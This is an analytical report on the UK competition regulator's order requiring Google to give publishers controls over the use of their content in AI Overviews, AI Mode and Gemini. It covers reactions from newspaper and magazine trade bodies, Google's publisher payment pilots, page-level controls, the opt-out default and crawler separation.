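Google's main response is that AI Overviews mostly remove "bounce clicks", where someone opens a page, finds one fact or sees that it isn't what they wanted, and goes straight back. According to PPC Land, Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, has called the remaining clicks "higher-quality clicks", with longer visits and a stronger intention to buy. If that is right, a site could lose many clicks without losing much of value.

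Agarwal and Sen tested this in their June revision. They measured how often people used the back button to return to Google, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything on the page, and how long they stayed. They found no meaningful difference in any of these measures between people who saw AI Overviews and people who didn't.

That is strong evidence against the bounce argument, because the extra clicks were such a large share of the total. In the revised figures, hiding the overview raised clicks from 0.37 to 0.62 per search. If one click in five were a bounce with the overview visible, and all the extra clicks were bounces, hiding the overview would raise the share of bounces to more than half, a change that should have shown up clearly.

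The test doesn't cover everything Google claims, because Agarwal and Sen did not measure purchases, subscriptions or advertising revenue. A reader who stays no longer than before may still be more likely to buy something. Agarwal and Sen also warn that time on a page is hard to measure accurately. Even so, a site that loses 39.8% of its clicks must earn about 66% more from each remaining click to bring in the same revenue.

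Google could settle the matter by running the same experiment on a much larger scale. It would hide AI Overviews from a random group of users and publish how many short and long visits different kinds of websites receive. Measuring the effect on revenue would also require publishers' own sales and subscription figures.

Google told the CMA that publishers could already judge the quality of visits by combining Search Console data with their own analytics. The CMA disagreed, and now expects Google to tell publishers whether a visit came from an AI feature or from the rest of Search. A newspaper could then see whether readers who arrive from AI Overviews stay longer or subscribe more often. That would test half of Google's claim, but the data would not cover people who read the overview and never visited. Those who did visit will also often have searched for different things from other readers,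 which makes the two groups harder to compare.

### What the CMA concluded about traffic

The Associated Press reported that the CMA found news publishers had lost traffic since AI Overviews arrived. The finding does not establish how much of that loss AI Overviews caused.

The CMA did not have to answer that question to justify the order. Its stated aim was to give publishers enough control, information and trust to make a real choice about how they deal with Google. One benefit it expects is that publishers will keep the traffic they need to make money, and it says it will check whether this happens. According to Press Gazette, the CMA also argued in January that Google's limits on publishers' choices could leave publishers with less money to invest in new content, particularly news.

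The CMA's estimate of the order's benefits rested partly on the share of news sites' visits that come from Google. Google disputed that share and said the CMA had therefore overstated the benefits. The CMA replied that any overestimate was smaller than the benefits it had left out of the calculation, and decided not to gather more evidence. That decision was defensible for an order that costs Google fairly little, but the same evidence would be a weak basis for setting a price on publishers' content, where the number of lost visits would matter much more.

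## Newspaper groups' welcome and the question of payment

Newspaper groups were among those who welcomed the order most warmly, largely because they hoped it would lead Google to pay for their work. The order doesn't require Google to pay anyone. Their hope depends on an argument about bargaining power, which the CMA also accepts, and Google's recent deals with publishers are an early test of that argument.

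### Three welcomes

*Google regulation crackdown in UK over AI use of publisher content* (Ponsford, 2026) collected reactions for Press Gazette on the day of the order. Theo Bamber, chief executive of the News Media Association, the trade body for UK national and regional newspapers, called the rules "a significant step towards levelling the playing field" and stressed that they are legally enforceable. Bamber said platforms such as Google had until now been able to dictate how they used news. Bamber did not criticise the order, and the only hint of a reservation was a description of fair compensation as something the industry was still working towards.

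Jon Slade, chief executive of the Financial Times, was more guarded. He said greater control and transparency "must be a good thing" and looked forward to seeing how the changes worked in practice, but he did not mention money. The newspaper had been more demanding in the consultation. According to the CMA, it thought six months was too long to wait and wanted separate controls for training, fine-tuning and grounding, partly to help publishers bargain.

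Paul Deegan, chief executive of the trade body News Media Canada, was the most enthusiastic of the three and the most open about the purpose of an opt-out. He said Google had held publishers everywhere to ransom by giving them no realistic way out. He said his group would press the Canadian government to force Google to offer an opt-out, because publishers needed to "create scarcity and friction" to bring technology companies to the negotiating table. Google has since given Canadian publishers the toggle anyway, but it could withdraw the toggle in Canada because the CMA's order does not cover answers shown to readers there.

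### What the association had asked for

The News Media Association also welcomed the CMA's draft in January, but asked for more. InPublishing's *NMA welcomes CMA proposals on Google Search* carries the statement by Owen Meredith, the association's chief executive at the time. Meredith doubted that rules on Google's behaviour would be enough and urged the CMA to consider separate crawlers for search and AI. Meredith also wanted the CMA to make Google negotiate fair and reasonable payment terms, arguing that publishers would otherwise still face "significant barriers to securing a fair price".

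The CMA had considered a rule of this kind for a second group of measures. In January it said it would not take the rule up for at least 12 months, because its other proposals would help UK businesses and consumers sooner. In its February response to the consultation, the News Media Association said it was "disappointing" that the CMA had not recognised how essential the rule was. The association asked the CMA to start consulting on the details, even if it enforced them later.

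The association did not think an opt-out could replace fair terms. The opt-out covers only AI features, not the value that news brings to ordinary search, which Parliament also wanted the CMA to be able to address. The association added that publishers had always been free, in theory, to leave Google Search altogether, but that this had never helped them negotiate a price.

That history is a fair warning, but it only partly applies to the new control. A newspaper that left Google Search would lose its largest outside source of readers, so Google had little reason to take a threat to leave seriously. A newspaper that left only the AI features should lose far fewer visits, since people in Pew's study rarely clicked on the sources cited in AI Overviews. The new threat is therefore more believable, though many publishers doubt they could afford to carry it out.

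The association also told the CMA that "bundled or imprecise controls would significantly weaken bargaining leverage." It thought that grounding in Gemini could become a significant source of revenue, but that Google would probably refuse to pay for training for fear of setting a precedent. A newspaper would then want to sell its content for grounding and withhold it from training. The final order leaves both uses under Google-Extended, which does not let a newspaper allow one and refuse the other. The association also warned that a single permission for every AI use would be legally risky, because many publishers have contracts with freelancers and agencies that limit reuse.

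Bamber mentioned none of this in June. The association had good reason to sound pleased, because it had won page-level control within Search and control over fine-tuning, and it still needed the CMA's help with payment. A short statement on the day of a decision is also a poor place to list everything that is missing. Bamber did not withdraw the demand for fair terms, and the welcome is weak evidence that the association now considered the order sufficient.

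### From an opt-out to a price

According to the bargaining argument, Google paid nothing before because a newspaper that refused to let its pages be used for AI also lost out in ordinary search, so it had little to bargain with. The order lets the newspaper refuse the AI use alone. If Google's answers are worse without the newspaper's reporting, Google should be willing to pay up to the value of what it would lose if the newspaper withdrew.

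Suppose a newspaper would earn £200,000 a year more outside the AI features than inside them, and its absence would cost Google £500,000 a year. Any annual payment between those amounts would leave both better off than if the newspaper withdrew. The price could fall anywhere in that range, but Google can probably wait longer for a deal than a newspaper can, which would push the price towards the lower end.

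Google will not make a deal if it can replace the newspaper cheaply, for example if other sites report the same facts and Google would lose only £50,000 without it. Google also does not need to pay if the newspaper would earn no more by leaving the AI features, because the newspaper then has no reason to leave.

Deegan spoke of scarcity because Google can easily find another account of a budget speech if one newspaper withdraws, but would find it much harder if most newspapers did. The association made a similar point in February, warning that Google could substitute other content if only a few publishers used the controls. It therefore wanted Google to tell publishers about the controls prominently and repeatedly. It was particularly concerned about small publishers with unique local reporting, who may be hard to replace but may not know that the controls exist.

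### The CMA's answer on payment terms

Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said on 3 June that publishers needed "appropriate bargaining power" over the use of their content. The CMA expects the order to improve their bargaining position, among other benefits, and gave this as a reason for some of the order's details. It included fine-tuning partly because control over it would help publishers negotiate. It also expects page-level control to let more publishers withdraw some of their content, including publishers that could never withdraw a whole site. The CMA expects this to give Google more reason to make sure publishers benefit from staying.

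The CMA also mentions payment when it considers whether opt-outs from training could make Google's AI worse. It expects any effect to be small, partly because Google could limit it by paying for content.

Still, payment is only something the CMA hopes will follow. Google could carry out every duty in the order without paying a single publisher.

DMG Media and the consumer group Which? wanted the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. Some consultation respondents argued that AI Overviews are so prominent that publishers may feel unable to leave them, in which case an opt-out would not secure fair value. The CMA said it still expected the order to help correct the imbalance. It acknowledged the concern, particularly after the changes to Search that Google announced in May, and promised to monitor whether publishers could obtain fair payment. "If needed", it would bring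 forward work on further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value".

The CMA gave no date for this and did not say what evidence would show the need, so publishers cannot know what they would have to show to end the delay. Waiting has some merit, since the regulator can learn from how publishers use the opt-out before it considers setting terms, but the delay hurts publishers.

Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen told the CMA that the opt-out might not lead to payment. The EU's copyright directive let publishers refuse the use of their content or demand a fee, but Davies and Cohen argued that the imbalance of power between publishers and Google undermined that right. They wanted the UK to adopt mandatory licensing instead. The CMA answered that its order was independent of copyright policy and would achieve its own aim. It thereby dealt with the legal overlap, but did not address their economic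 point that publishers may have a right to refuse and still not be paid.

### Google's news pilot and its reported conditions

Google was already paying some publishers when the CMA issued the order. In December 2025 it announced a pilot programme for AI features in Google News, with The Washington Post and The Guardian among the first partners. The Information, a technology news site, reports that the pilot offers publishers promotion in AI-written article overviews in Google News and in Gemini. The CMA had not yet published even a draft of the order, so the order cannot have prompted the programme, but regulators may still have had some influence. The CMA had designated Google two months earlier, and that December the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google used publishers' content in AI search without paying them properly or letting them refuse.

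In June, Google published a policy paper on AI governance in the United States that comes close to the bargaining argument. *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026) quotes Google as writing that controls such as Google-Extended "enable markets to work and allocate value where appropriate". Google still maintained that training on publicly available web pages is legal without permission, so it accepted that publishers might sell their consent but not that it needed to buy it.

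On 25 June, Ann Gehan published the first of the reports that Google was attaching demanding conditions to the news pilot, in The Information. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* summarises her report and attributes the account to one unnamed source. Google was asking publishers that joined to grant it broad rights over their content, which could include using it to train its models. Google also planned to end the older programme that paid publishers an annual fee to feature their articles in Google News, so publishers that declined to join the pilot would eventually lose that fee.

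The New York Post reported on the pilot the next day. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) cites that report for the claim that Google had "reportedly threatened" to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opted out of AI Overviews. A publisher would then lose access to the new deal by using the control that the CMA had just ordered, whereas in The Information's account it would lose an old fee by declining a new deal.

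A Google spokesperson told The Information that the company had been expanding its partnerships as people's news preferences changed, and was exploring how AI could "drive more engaged audiences". The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that Google would end the old fees, and did not address an exclusion for opting out, though the report Google was answering does not seem to have raised the exclusion.

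If both reports are right, a newspaper that opts out of AI Overviews cannot join the pilot, and will also lose its fee from the older programme when Google ends it. That would weaken its bargaining position. The newspaper in the earlier example stood to gain £200,000 a year by leaving the AI features. If leaving also cost it a £150,000 deal, it would gain only £50,000, and Google could persuade it to stay for little more than that.

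Whether this is unfair depends on what the £150,000 is for. If Google is paying to use articles in AI Overviews, it has no reason to pay a newspaper that withholds them, and the money is the price that the bargaining argument predicts. If Google is paying for features in Google News, it is using money for one product to obtain consent for another. Google's description of the pilot centres on Google News, which favours the second reading, but the first is also possible because the rights it reportedly wants are broad enough to cover AI Overviews.

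### When a payment becomes an incentive

The condition matters because of the legal basis for the opt-out. The 2024 Act allows the CMA to impose only certain types of rule, and the CMA based the controls on the type that prevents a firm from "requiring or incentivising" people to use its other products alongside the designated one. The CMA applied this to Google's generative AI and its ordinary search engine. A payment that a publisher can receive only by staying in AI Overviews looks like such an incentive.

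But the phrase describes the CMA's power to make the order, not a duty on Google. Google must offer effective controls and not penalise publishers for using them. Under the CMA's notes, Google may also strike deals with publishers over their use of the controls. The CMA can hardly have meant to forbid every payment for staying in, because publishers could then never sell what the order allows them to withhold.

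A publisher that opted out and then lost money it had been receiving for something else would have a stronger complaint, and could argue that Google had penalised it for using the control. Google could answer that it was ending the old fee for everyone, whether or not they had opted out, and that it did not have to offer anyone a new deal. The reported exclusion is harder to defend this way because it would apply only to publishers that had used the control. The outcome would then depend largely on whether refusing a publisher a new benefit counts as a penalty. Neither the CMA nor any other authority has found that the reported terms break the order, which was not yet in force when the reports appeared.

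### Payments since June

Google has since expanded the news pilot. BNN Bloomberg's *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026) carries a Reuters report of 15 October that CNN, Axios and the Financial Times had joined the programme, which included more than 400 publications worldwide. Google pays the publishers for wider rights to use their content in new AI features. The companies did not disclose the financial terms. CNN said the deal fitted its strategy of protecting its intellectual property.

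The growth in deals fits the bargaining argument, but it would look much the same if publishers had signed mainly to avoid losing their old fees. Google said in December 2025 that it had formed paid partnerships with more than 3,000 publications, platforms and content providers over the previous few years. If Google ends older payments as it signs new deals, the number of AI deals can rise without publishers earning more in total. The CMA plans to treat deals between Google and publishers as a possible sign that Google has more reason to pay. The CMA would need to subtract the payments that have ended and consider what each publisher would have lost by refusing.

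Google is also testing a separate scheme, the AI contribution pilot, which pays for content after its AI has used it. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Google pays when it judges that a publisher's content has "significantly" contributed to answers in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Publishers see a monthly sum in Search Console but no explanation of how Google calculated it, and they can leave the scheme at any time. The scheme has appealed more to small and medium-sized publishers than to large ones and extends well beyond news. Google confirmed that it was running an early test of how best to reward high-quality content.

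The basis for payment is surprising because it closely resembles the "significant contribution" test that Google had opposed for source links in February. A rough estimate may be good enough to set a monthly payment but not to decide which links belong under a particular answer. Still, Google evidently has some way of estimating how much a publisher contributes, and that estimate would help the publisher in a negotiation.

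About 100 publishers were taking part in the scheme by late September, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. *Here's how much Google is testing paying web publishers* (Schoon, 2026) notes that the amounts vary widely. *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that participants also find the payments hard to predict and track each month, and cites an Ars Technica article that calls the amounts tiny. Critics quoted by Davies and Guaglione suspect that the scheme is mainly a "legal fig leaf". It does at least show that Google will pay for grounding, which the News Media Association had hoped to sell. But Google alone decides what a contribution is worth, so publishers are accepting a price they did not negotiate.

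The CMA has meanwhile turned to other parts of Google's search business. Southern (2026), in *Google Must Give Notice Before Significant Ranking Changes*, reports that its fair-ranking rule of 17 June came with another on the portability of search data. On 23 September the CMA opened a consultation on user choice, and it published the responses on 26 October (CMA, *Google's general search services*, 2026). None of these measures sets payment terms for publishers.

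The CMA's 12-month delay on fair terms will end in January 2027 at the earliest. Google's first compliance report is due the same month, but the CMA's outline for it does not include payments. To find out whether publishers are getting a fair price, the CMA will therefore probably have to use its legal powers to ask Google and the publishers what their deals contain.

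## Magazine publishers' objection to a single switch

Magazine publishers were less pleased with the order than the newspaper groups. Their main complaint was that publishers must appear in all of Google's AI search features or in none. The Professional Publishers Association (PPA), which represents more than 200 publishers, from large consumer titles to small specialist ones, welcomed the control over fine-tuning and the page-level opt-out in its June statement. But its chief executive, Sajeeda Merali, called it "disappointing" that publishers could not choose by feature or by purpose. The PPA had asked for both kinds of choice during the consultation and warned that grouping the features would leave publishers with "all or nothing" decisions.

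Merali is right about the features. She also said that publishers that let Google train on their content cannot opt out of grounding, which is true of the Gemini app but not of Google Search.

### Why a publisher might want one feature without the other

A publisher that opts out of AI Overviews still has its usual listing further down the page. AI Mode fills the whole page, so a publisher that opts out of it has no other listing there.

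A magazine that tests kitchen appliances might want to withdraw from AI Overviews but stay in AI Mode. When someone searches for the best air fryer, an AI Overview may give the magazine's verdict above the link to its test, and many people will read no further. If the magazine withdraws, anyone who wants the verdict has to visit its site, provided no other site has repeated it. In AI Mode, someone may ask several questions about capacity, noise and price before choosing, and a link in one of those answers is the magazine's only chance of a visit.

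Another publisher, such as a current affairs weekly, could want the reverse. It might feel unable to leave AI Overviews because they are so prominent, a concern that DMG Media and the PPA raised with the CMA. But it might refuse AI Mode, where people can keep asking follow-up questions and never need the article.

The toggle also covers AI features in Discover, which complicates the choice further. Shehata (2026), in *Top Stories in AI Overviews*, writes that many of the publishers he works with get 70% or more of their Google traffic from Discover. Only part of that traffic can come from AI features, but a magazine that leaves AI Overviews to protect its search clicks must also risk that part.

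It is hard to say how many publishers would use a separate choice. Agarwal and Sen's result for AI Mode is only suggestive, and Google does not yet give publishers click figures for either feature, so a publisher offered two switches would at first have to guess how to set them.

The complaint is stronger as a point about bargaining. One publisher, whose name the CMA withheld, argued in *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google’s general search services* that it was "highly unlikely" to leave all of Google's AI search features at once. Without separate controls, it might not opt out of anything. Google would then have no reason to pay for the publisher's content in AI Mode, because the publisher could not risk leaving AI Overviews.

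### Training without grounding

Under the CMA's notes, Google-Extended covers all training, plus grounding outside Search, while a separate toggle covers grounding inside Search. A magazine can therefore let Google train on its articles by leaving Google-Extended alone and use the toggle to keep them out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, although Merali had said there was no way to do this.

| What a publisher might want | Possible? |
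|---|---|
| Allow training, refuse AI Overviews and AI Mode | Yes |
| Allow AI Overviews and AI Mode, refuse training | Yes |
| Allow training, refuse grounding in Gemini | No |
| Allow grounding in Gemini, refuse training | No |
| Allow training, refuse fine-tuning | No |
| Allow AI Overviews, refuse AI Mode | No |

The PPA's statement also describes "a single control" across crawling, training and grounding. There are two controls, and neither stops Google from crawling a site. The PPA may have had Google-Extended in mind, since the CMA had just declined to split it.

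The separation between the training and grounding controls in Search is not fully secure, though. The binding text, the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, requires controls that cover both uses, but not a separate control for each. Only the CMA's notes, which are less strict, set out the split. Google has already built the two controls separately, so it seems unlikely to merge them.

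Outside Search, the CMA had narrower aims. It wanted to stop Google from using its position in search to gain an advantage over other AI companies, and it wanted to make clear to publishers what Google-Extended does. It saw no evidence that either aim required separate choices for training and grounding in Gemini.

Google's objection about free-riding doesn't apply to the publisher Merali described, which would allow training but refuse grounding. That publisher would help Google build its models and get no visits in return. Google could reply that splitting the control would also let publishers refuse training and allow grounding, but it has already accepted both combinations inside Search.

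### One product or several

Google told the CMA that Search is an integrated product, not a collection of separable features. It also said that AI Overviews and AI Mode change constantly and increasingly work as one, because people can move between them without losing the context of their question. Google used this last point to argue against separate data for each feature, but it is also the best argument against separate switches.

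If the appliance magazine stayed in AI Overviews but left AI Mode, someone could read its verdict in an overview and then ask a follow-up question in AI Mode. Google would then have to stop retrieving the magazine's pages, but the verdict could still be in the text carried over from the overview. To keep the magazine's work out of AI Mode completely, Google would also have to remove the verdict from the conversation, even though the person had already read it.

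That would make a separate choice imperfect but still useful, because AI Mode would be unable to fetch the magazine's other tests to answer the follow-up. Google also treats AI Overviews and AI Mode as distinct products when it suits it, such as when it announces how many people use each. The unnamed publisher also found the argument about constant change unconvincing. It pointed out that AI Overviews and AI Mode were the first significant new search interfaces in decades, and expected Google to keep the number small to avoid confusing people. The publisher was writing about data, but a short list of features would also make separate switches manageable.

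The CMA accepted that separate controls for each feature "could also be effective". It rejected them because they might be more onerous and could make the choice too complicated for publishers, and because it had seen no evidence that they were necessary.

The worry about complexity is odd given that the CMA requires page-level control, which could involve thousands of individual settings. A second switch in Search Console looks simple by comparison, and a publisher that didn't want it could ignore it. Complexity is a better argument against separate switches for future features, which a single switch can cover automatically. With separate switches, Google would need a default for each new feature, and a publisher that had opted its magazine out of both AI Overviews and AI Mode might be included in the next one without realizing it. Google could avoid this by keeping the general switch and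 letting publishers make exceptions.

The CMA treated pages differently partly because it expected page-level control to help publishers bargain. It also noted that Google already offers comparable page-by-page controls elsewhere in Search.

The day after the order, Press Gazette put the PPA's complaint to Will Hayter, the CMA's executive director for digital markets. Hayter replied that page-level control gave publishers "a significant degree of granular control" (Ponsford, 2026, *Press Gazette meets the UK civil servant trying to regulate Google*). He said the CMA had heard the case for letting publishers choose between AI Mode and AI Overviews, but did not think the choice was necessary to get "more effective negotiations" between publishers and Google.

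Hayter's answer is more useful than the decision's remarks on complexity because it gives a test. By his standard, the separate choice is necessary if tying the features together stops publishers from credibly threatening to leave. The unnamed publisher had told the CMA that this could happen. A prediction from one company with a stake in the outcome is not strong evidence, but the CMA had no record of publishers using the controls to compare it with. The CMA now plans to track how different types of publisher use the controls and what obstacles they face, which should provide better evidence.

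### When choosing pages is enough

Hayter's argument holds if choosing pages gives publishers most of what choosing features would. That depends on the publisher's traffic, as an example with invented figures shows.

Suppose the appliance magazine has 40 product tests and 2,000 recipes. Many other sites have similar recipes, so Google can answer without the magazine's. If the magazine withdrew its recipes from Google's AI features, each would lose the 30 visits a month it gets from links there. The tests are harder to replace. If the magazine withdrew them, each would gain 1,000 visits a month from people who could no longer get the verdict from Google.

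If the magazine takes its whole site out, it gains 40,000 visits on the tests but loses 60,000 on the recipes, so it is better off staying in. If it takes out only the tests, it gains the 40,000 visits and loses none.

A magazine that keeps all its tests in one folder can already do this with the toggle. The page-level control due in March 2027 will help if the tests are scattered among other articles in sections such as cooking, cleaning and gardening. It will also let the magazine withdraw a single test that AI Overviews keep misquoting. The CMA mentioned this kind of withdrawal when it declined to require a complaints process for wrong attribution.

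Suppose the net gain of 1,000 visits per test comes from gaining 1,300 by leaving AI Overviews and losing 300 by leaving AI Mode. With separate switches, the magazine could leave only AI Overviews and gain 52,000 visits across its 40 tests. Page-level control alone would gain it 40,000, which is most of the benefit.

But if each test gained 800 visits by leaving AI Overviews and lost 1,000 by leaving AI Mode, the magazine would lose 200 visits on every test it withdrew. It would withdraw none, and so miss the 32,000 visits it would have gained with a separate switch for each feature. Selecting different tests wouldn't help, because every withdrawn page leaves both features. Merali's complaint is strongest for publishers in this position, but nobody outside Google can tell how many there are without click figures for each feature.

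The control also can't be applied to part of a page, so a magazine can't use it to offer Google the introduction to a test while withholding the verdict. The HTML attribute data-nosnippet can hide part of a page from AI summaries, as Shehata points out, but it also keeps that text out of the ordinary search preview. The order requires page-level control only for grounding inside Search, not for training or for Gemini.

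The control's usefulness to a magazine with thousands of articles will depend largely on whether the magazine's publishing system can set it automatically. Guardian Media Group and the News Media Association told the CMA that Google could use a tag in each page, like those it already supports for other purposes. An editor could then mark an article as exclusive, and the publishing system would add the tag. Google's objection about recrawling has some basis, because Google would learn of a changed tag only when it next visited the page, but it already accepts that delay with nosnippet.

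Google also told the CMA that requiring page-level controls to be automatable, interoperable or fast-acting would be disproportionate. The CMA's order required that publishers be able to withhold pages "effectively and efficiently", but did not include those three terms. The CMA said it would discuss the design with Google. A control that an editor had to set by hand for each article might technically meet the page-level requirement, but would be hard to call efficient for a large site. In June the PPA asked the CMA to clarify how the page-level control would work. In August the CMA published a short guide that restates the requirement.

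### Top Stories inside AI Overviews

While publishers were arguing about which AI features they could opt out of, Google began putting Top Stories carousels, an ordinary search feature, inside AI Overviews. In July, NewzDash reported that the carousel appeared within an AI Overview in 15.5% of the US results it tracked and 17.46% of the UK ones. These are shares of trending-news results that included Top Stories, not of all searches.

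For entertainment, the rate was about 35% in the US and 32% in the UK, but for health it was 1.5% in the US and zero in the UK. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026) gives earlier NewzDash figures, in which AI Overviews appeared on about 61% of health searches and 24% of entertainment searches. A health magazine deciding whether to opt out therefore has to think mainly about the summaries, while a celebrity magazine also has to consider its place in Top Stories.

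Shehata infers that publishers who opt out would almost certainly disappear from the embedded carousel, because the carousel consists of links and the toggle removes a site's links from AI Overviews. Google had not confirmed this, and its help page did not cover the case, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now*.

Even if Shehata is right, what a magazine loses by opting out depends on how Google arranges the page. Google might keep the Top Stories carousel inside the overview and give the magazine's place to another publisher. The magazine would then be missing from Top Stories for that search, because there would be no separate carousel outside the overview. Or Google might move the carousel back outside the overview, where the magazine would still be eligible to appear. The first seems more likely, since the second would mean rearranging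 the page for every publisher because one had opted out.

The order's ban on penalizing publishers that opt out probably would not help. It covers only the parts of Search "outside of search generative AI features", and Google could argue that this carousel is inside one. A publisher could answer that Top Stories is an ordinary feature and that Google chose to move it. But Google moved it for everyone, so it would be hard to show that Google meant to punish sites that opt out. If Google moves more ordinary features into AI Overviews, publishers will lose more by opting out, even if the switch itself does not change.

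There is reason to be cautious about NewzDash's percentages. The company sells news publishers a service that tracks their visibility, and Search Engine Journal notes that NewzDash did not publish its sample sizes or the dates when it collected the data. The zero for health in the UK could be based on very few results. Kyle Sutton, head of SEO at The Washington Post, said he was also seeing embedded carousels more often, which supports the trend but not the exact figures. Shehata had no data on whether people click more on a carousel inside an overview than on a separate one.

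NewzDash said it would test whether sites that opt out disappear from the embedded carousel, but it does not appear to have published a result by early December. A publisher could run its own test by excluding one section, such as film coverage, for a few weeks. It would first need to record how often that section's articles appeared in each version of the carousel. It would also need to track a similar section that it had not excluded, because the number of Top Stories results rises and falls with the news.

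## Objections to the opt-out default, the shared crawler and the timetable

The PPA wanted a more precise opt-out, but other critics thought publishers should not have to opt out at all. Jason Kint, chief executive of Digital Content Next, a US trade body for online publishers, praised the CMA's work in the reactions Ponsford collected on 3 June. But he objected that copyright is "not an opt-out regime – it's opt-in". On that view, anyone who wants to use a work must ask first, whereas the order lets Google keep using a page in AI Overviews until the site's owner tells it to stop.

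Several respondents had objected to an opt-out default in the consultation. The Movement for an Open Web, which campaigns against large platforms' power over the web, argued that publishers had agreed to let Google crawl their pages only for ordinary search listings. It said an opt-out "improperly shifts the burden from Google to copyright holders". DMG Media, which has to obtain its readers' consent under data protection law, wanted Google to obtain publishers' consent in a similar way. Failing that, it asked for a simple, prominent and easy-to-use opt-out.

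The Movement for an Open Web had earlier asked for less. In June 2025 it complained to the CMA and the EU with Foxglove and the Independent Publishers Alliance. The complaint, Foxglove's *Google's Interference with Freedom of Speech and Consumer Access to News* (2025), asks on its cover for interim measures to stop Google using web content for AI Overviews "without providing an opt out". Interim measures are meant to limit damage while a regulator investigates, so asking for an opt-out then was compatible with wanting a stronger final remedy. Still, 11 months later the CMA delivered what the complaint had asked for.

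### Copyright and the CMA's answer

Kint's rule is right as a general principle, but copyright law has exceptions, and whether they cover AI is disputed. The EU's 2019 copyright directive, for example, allows companies to mine text and data from pages they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right. The British government was still working on its policy when the CMA made its decision.

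The CMA gave these critics the same answer it gave Davies and Cohen, that its order is independent of copyright policy. This doesn't answer Kint's argument, but publishers can still make it in court. If the order is separate from copyright, a publisher that leaves the toggle on should still be able to argue that Google needed its permission. The Movement for an Open Web feared that Google would treat a failure to opt out as a waiver.

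The CMA also had critics on the other side. CCIA, a trade body for computer and communications companies, warned that Google might hold back new services in the UK if it had to keep its systems separate. The International Centre for Law and Economics shared Google's objection that the order would restrict Google more than other AI developers. An opt-in rule would have widened that gap, because the CMA would have decided for Google alone a question that the government was still considering for all AI developers.

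Kint also complained that the order does nothing about the work Google has already used to train its models without permission or payment. That is correct, but this type of order could hardly have covered past use, because conduct requirements apply only to future conduct. The Movement for an Open Web made this point and asked the CMA to open a separate investigation under the Competition Act 1998 so that publishers could claim for past losses.

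### Is the default a "red herring"?

When Press Gazette asked why publishers were not opted out by default, Hayter called the question "a bit of a red herring in this context". In Ponsford's interview, he contrasted publishers with consumers, who may have accepted a company's terms by default. The contrast suggests he expects publishers, as businesses, to find the setting and decide for themselves.

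That is plausible for the Financial Times, but less so for the small shops and hobbyists' blogs that the order also counts as publishers, many of whose owners may never open Search Console. Even larger publishers do not always use the controls available to them. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026) cites an internal Google document showing that fewer sites opted out through Google-Extended than blocked similar crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot. A few publishers told the CMA that they had stayed in partly because they were unsure how Google-Extended worked. The order requires clearer explanations, which should help publishers like these but won't help owners who never read them.

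The default also affects bargaining. Suppose 100 sites could each supply the answer to a question, and only 10 of their owners ever change the setting. Google could use at least 90 of the sites under an opt-out, but at most 10 under an opt-in unless it persuaded more owners to agree. An opt-in would therefore give Google much more reason to negotiate, and better negotiations were Hayter's own aim.

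An opt-in might still have disappointed publishers. Google could have put a consent button in Search Console, and any site that feared losing its place in AI Overviews to a competitor would have been tempted to press it immediately, without being paid. So the default probably matters less than Kint implied, but it still matters. One of the powers the CMA used to make the order concerns how a firm presents "options or default settings", although that is a power over presentation and would not obviously have let the CMA choose the default.

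### Who holds the switch

*The Freelance*, published by the London freelance branch of the National Union of Journalists, called the form of the rule "a win for Google". Its article *A step toward reining in Google* argues that Google need only adjust robots.txt, which gives sites "some crude control", and that Google has long fought to prevent any other kind. This is only partly right, because Google-Extended does work through robots.txt but Google put the new toggle in Search Console. The article's broader suspicion that Google gains time by complying in ways that suit itself is harder to dismiss, because Google designs both controls.

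Freelance journalists have a further problem, which the article does not raise. Whoever runs the website controls the toggle, so a freelance who has kept the copyright in a piece cannot take it out of AI Overviews if the newspaper that published it stays in. An opt-in rule would solve this only if Google had to ask the copyright owner as well as the publisher.

The British Copyright Council, which represents rights holders across the creative industries, was milder. Florian Koempel of the council saw "promising signs" and "tender steps in the right direction", even if they were confined to news publishers for now. The council also wrote that the ruling does not apply to film, books, games, design or photography. That is a mistake, because a photographer with a portfolio site, for example, is a publisher under the order and can use the controls. But she has no control over her pictures on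 other people's sites, so the order may well do as little for many photographers as the council supposed.

### Separate crawlers

Many publishers did not trust Google to respect a setting inside its own systems, where they cannot see what Google does with a page after Googlebot fetches it. They wanted crawler separation, under which Google would use different programs to collect pages for search and for AI.

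The CMA considered having Google use three crawlers: one for the search index, one for training and fine-tuning, and one for grounding. A newspaper could then allow the first and disallow the other two in robots.txt, or block them at its server. Its logs would record each crawler's visits separately.

The BBC, DMG Media, the PPA and others told the CMA that separate crawlers would give them data they could act on and more reason to trust Google. DMG Media and others added that separate crawlers would work better with outside tools and content marketplaces. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, also argued for separation. It sells tools for managing crawlers, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome.

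The CMA accepted that separate crawlers could work but not that they would work better than the toggle. Google's search crawler would still copy every page in full, even if a publisher blocked the AI crawlers, and Google could pass that copy to its AI features internally. The CMA would therefore have to forbid this and monitor Google's systems, as it must with the toggle.

This is a good answer to the argument about trust. A newspaper could tell from its logs that the grounding crawler had not visited its site, but not what Google did with the search crawler's copy.

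The CMA said that effective and efficient controls would achieve its aim without separate crawlers. This is a weaker answer to the argument about independence. With separate crawlers, a publisher could block a single page as soon as it liked, without waiting until March 2027 for Google to build a page-level control, and could use the same methods for Google as for OpenAI. The European Publishers Council and Cloudflare both accepted that well-developed controls could still help publishers.

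### What separation would cost

The CMA has to choose the less onerous of two equally effective remedies. It found separation and the controls "comparably effective", so it could choose separation only if that was no more onerous than the controls. Google called separation an extreme structural remedy with no tangible benefit to consumers.

| Cost of crawler separation | Estimate per year | Whose estimate |
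|---|---|---|
| Google's direct costs | Over £150 million | Google |
| Costs to other businesses | Hundreds of millions of pounds | Google |
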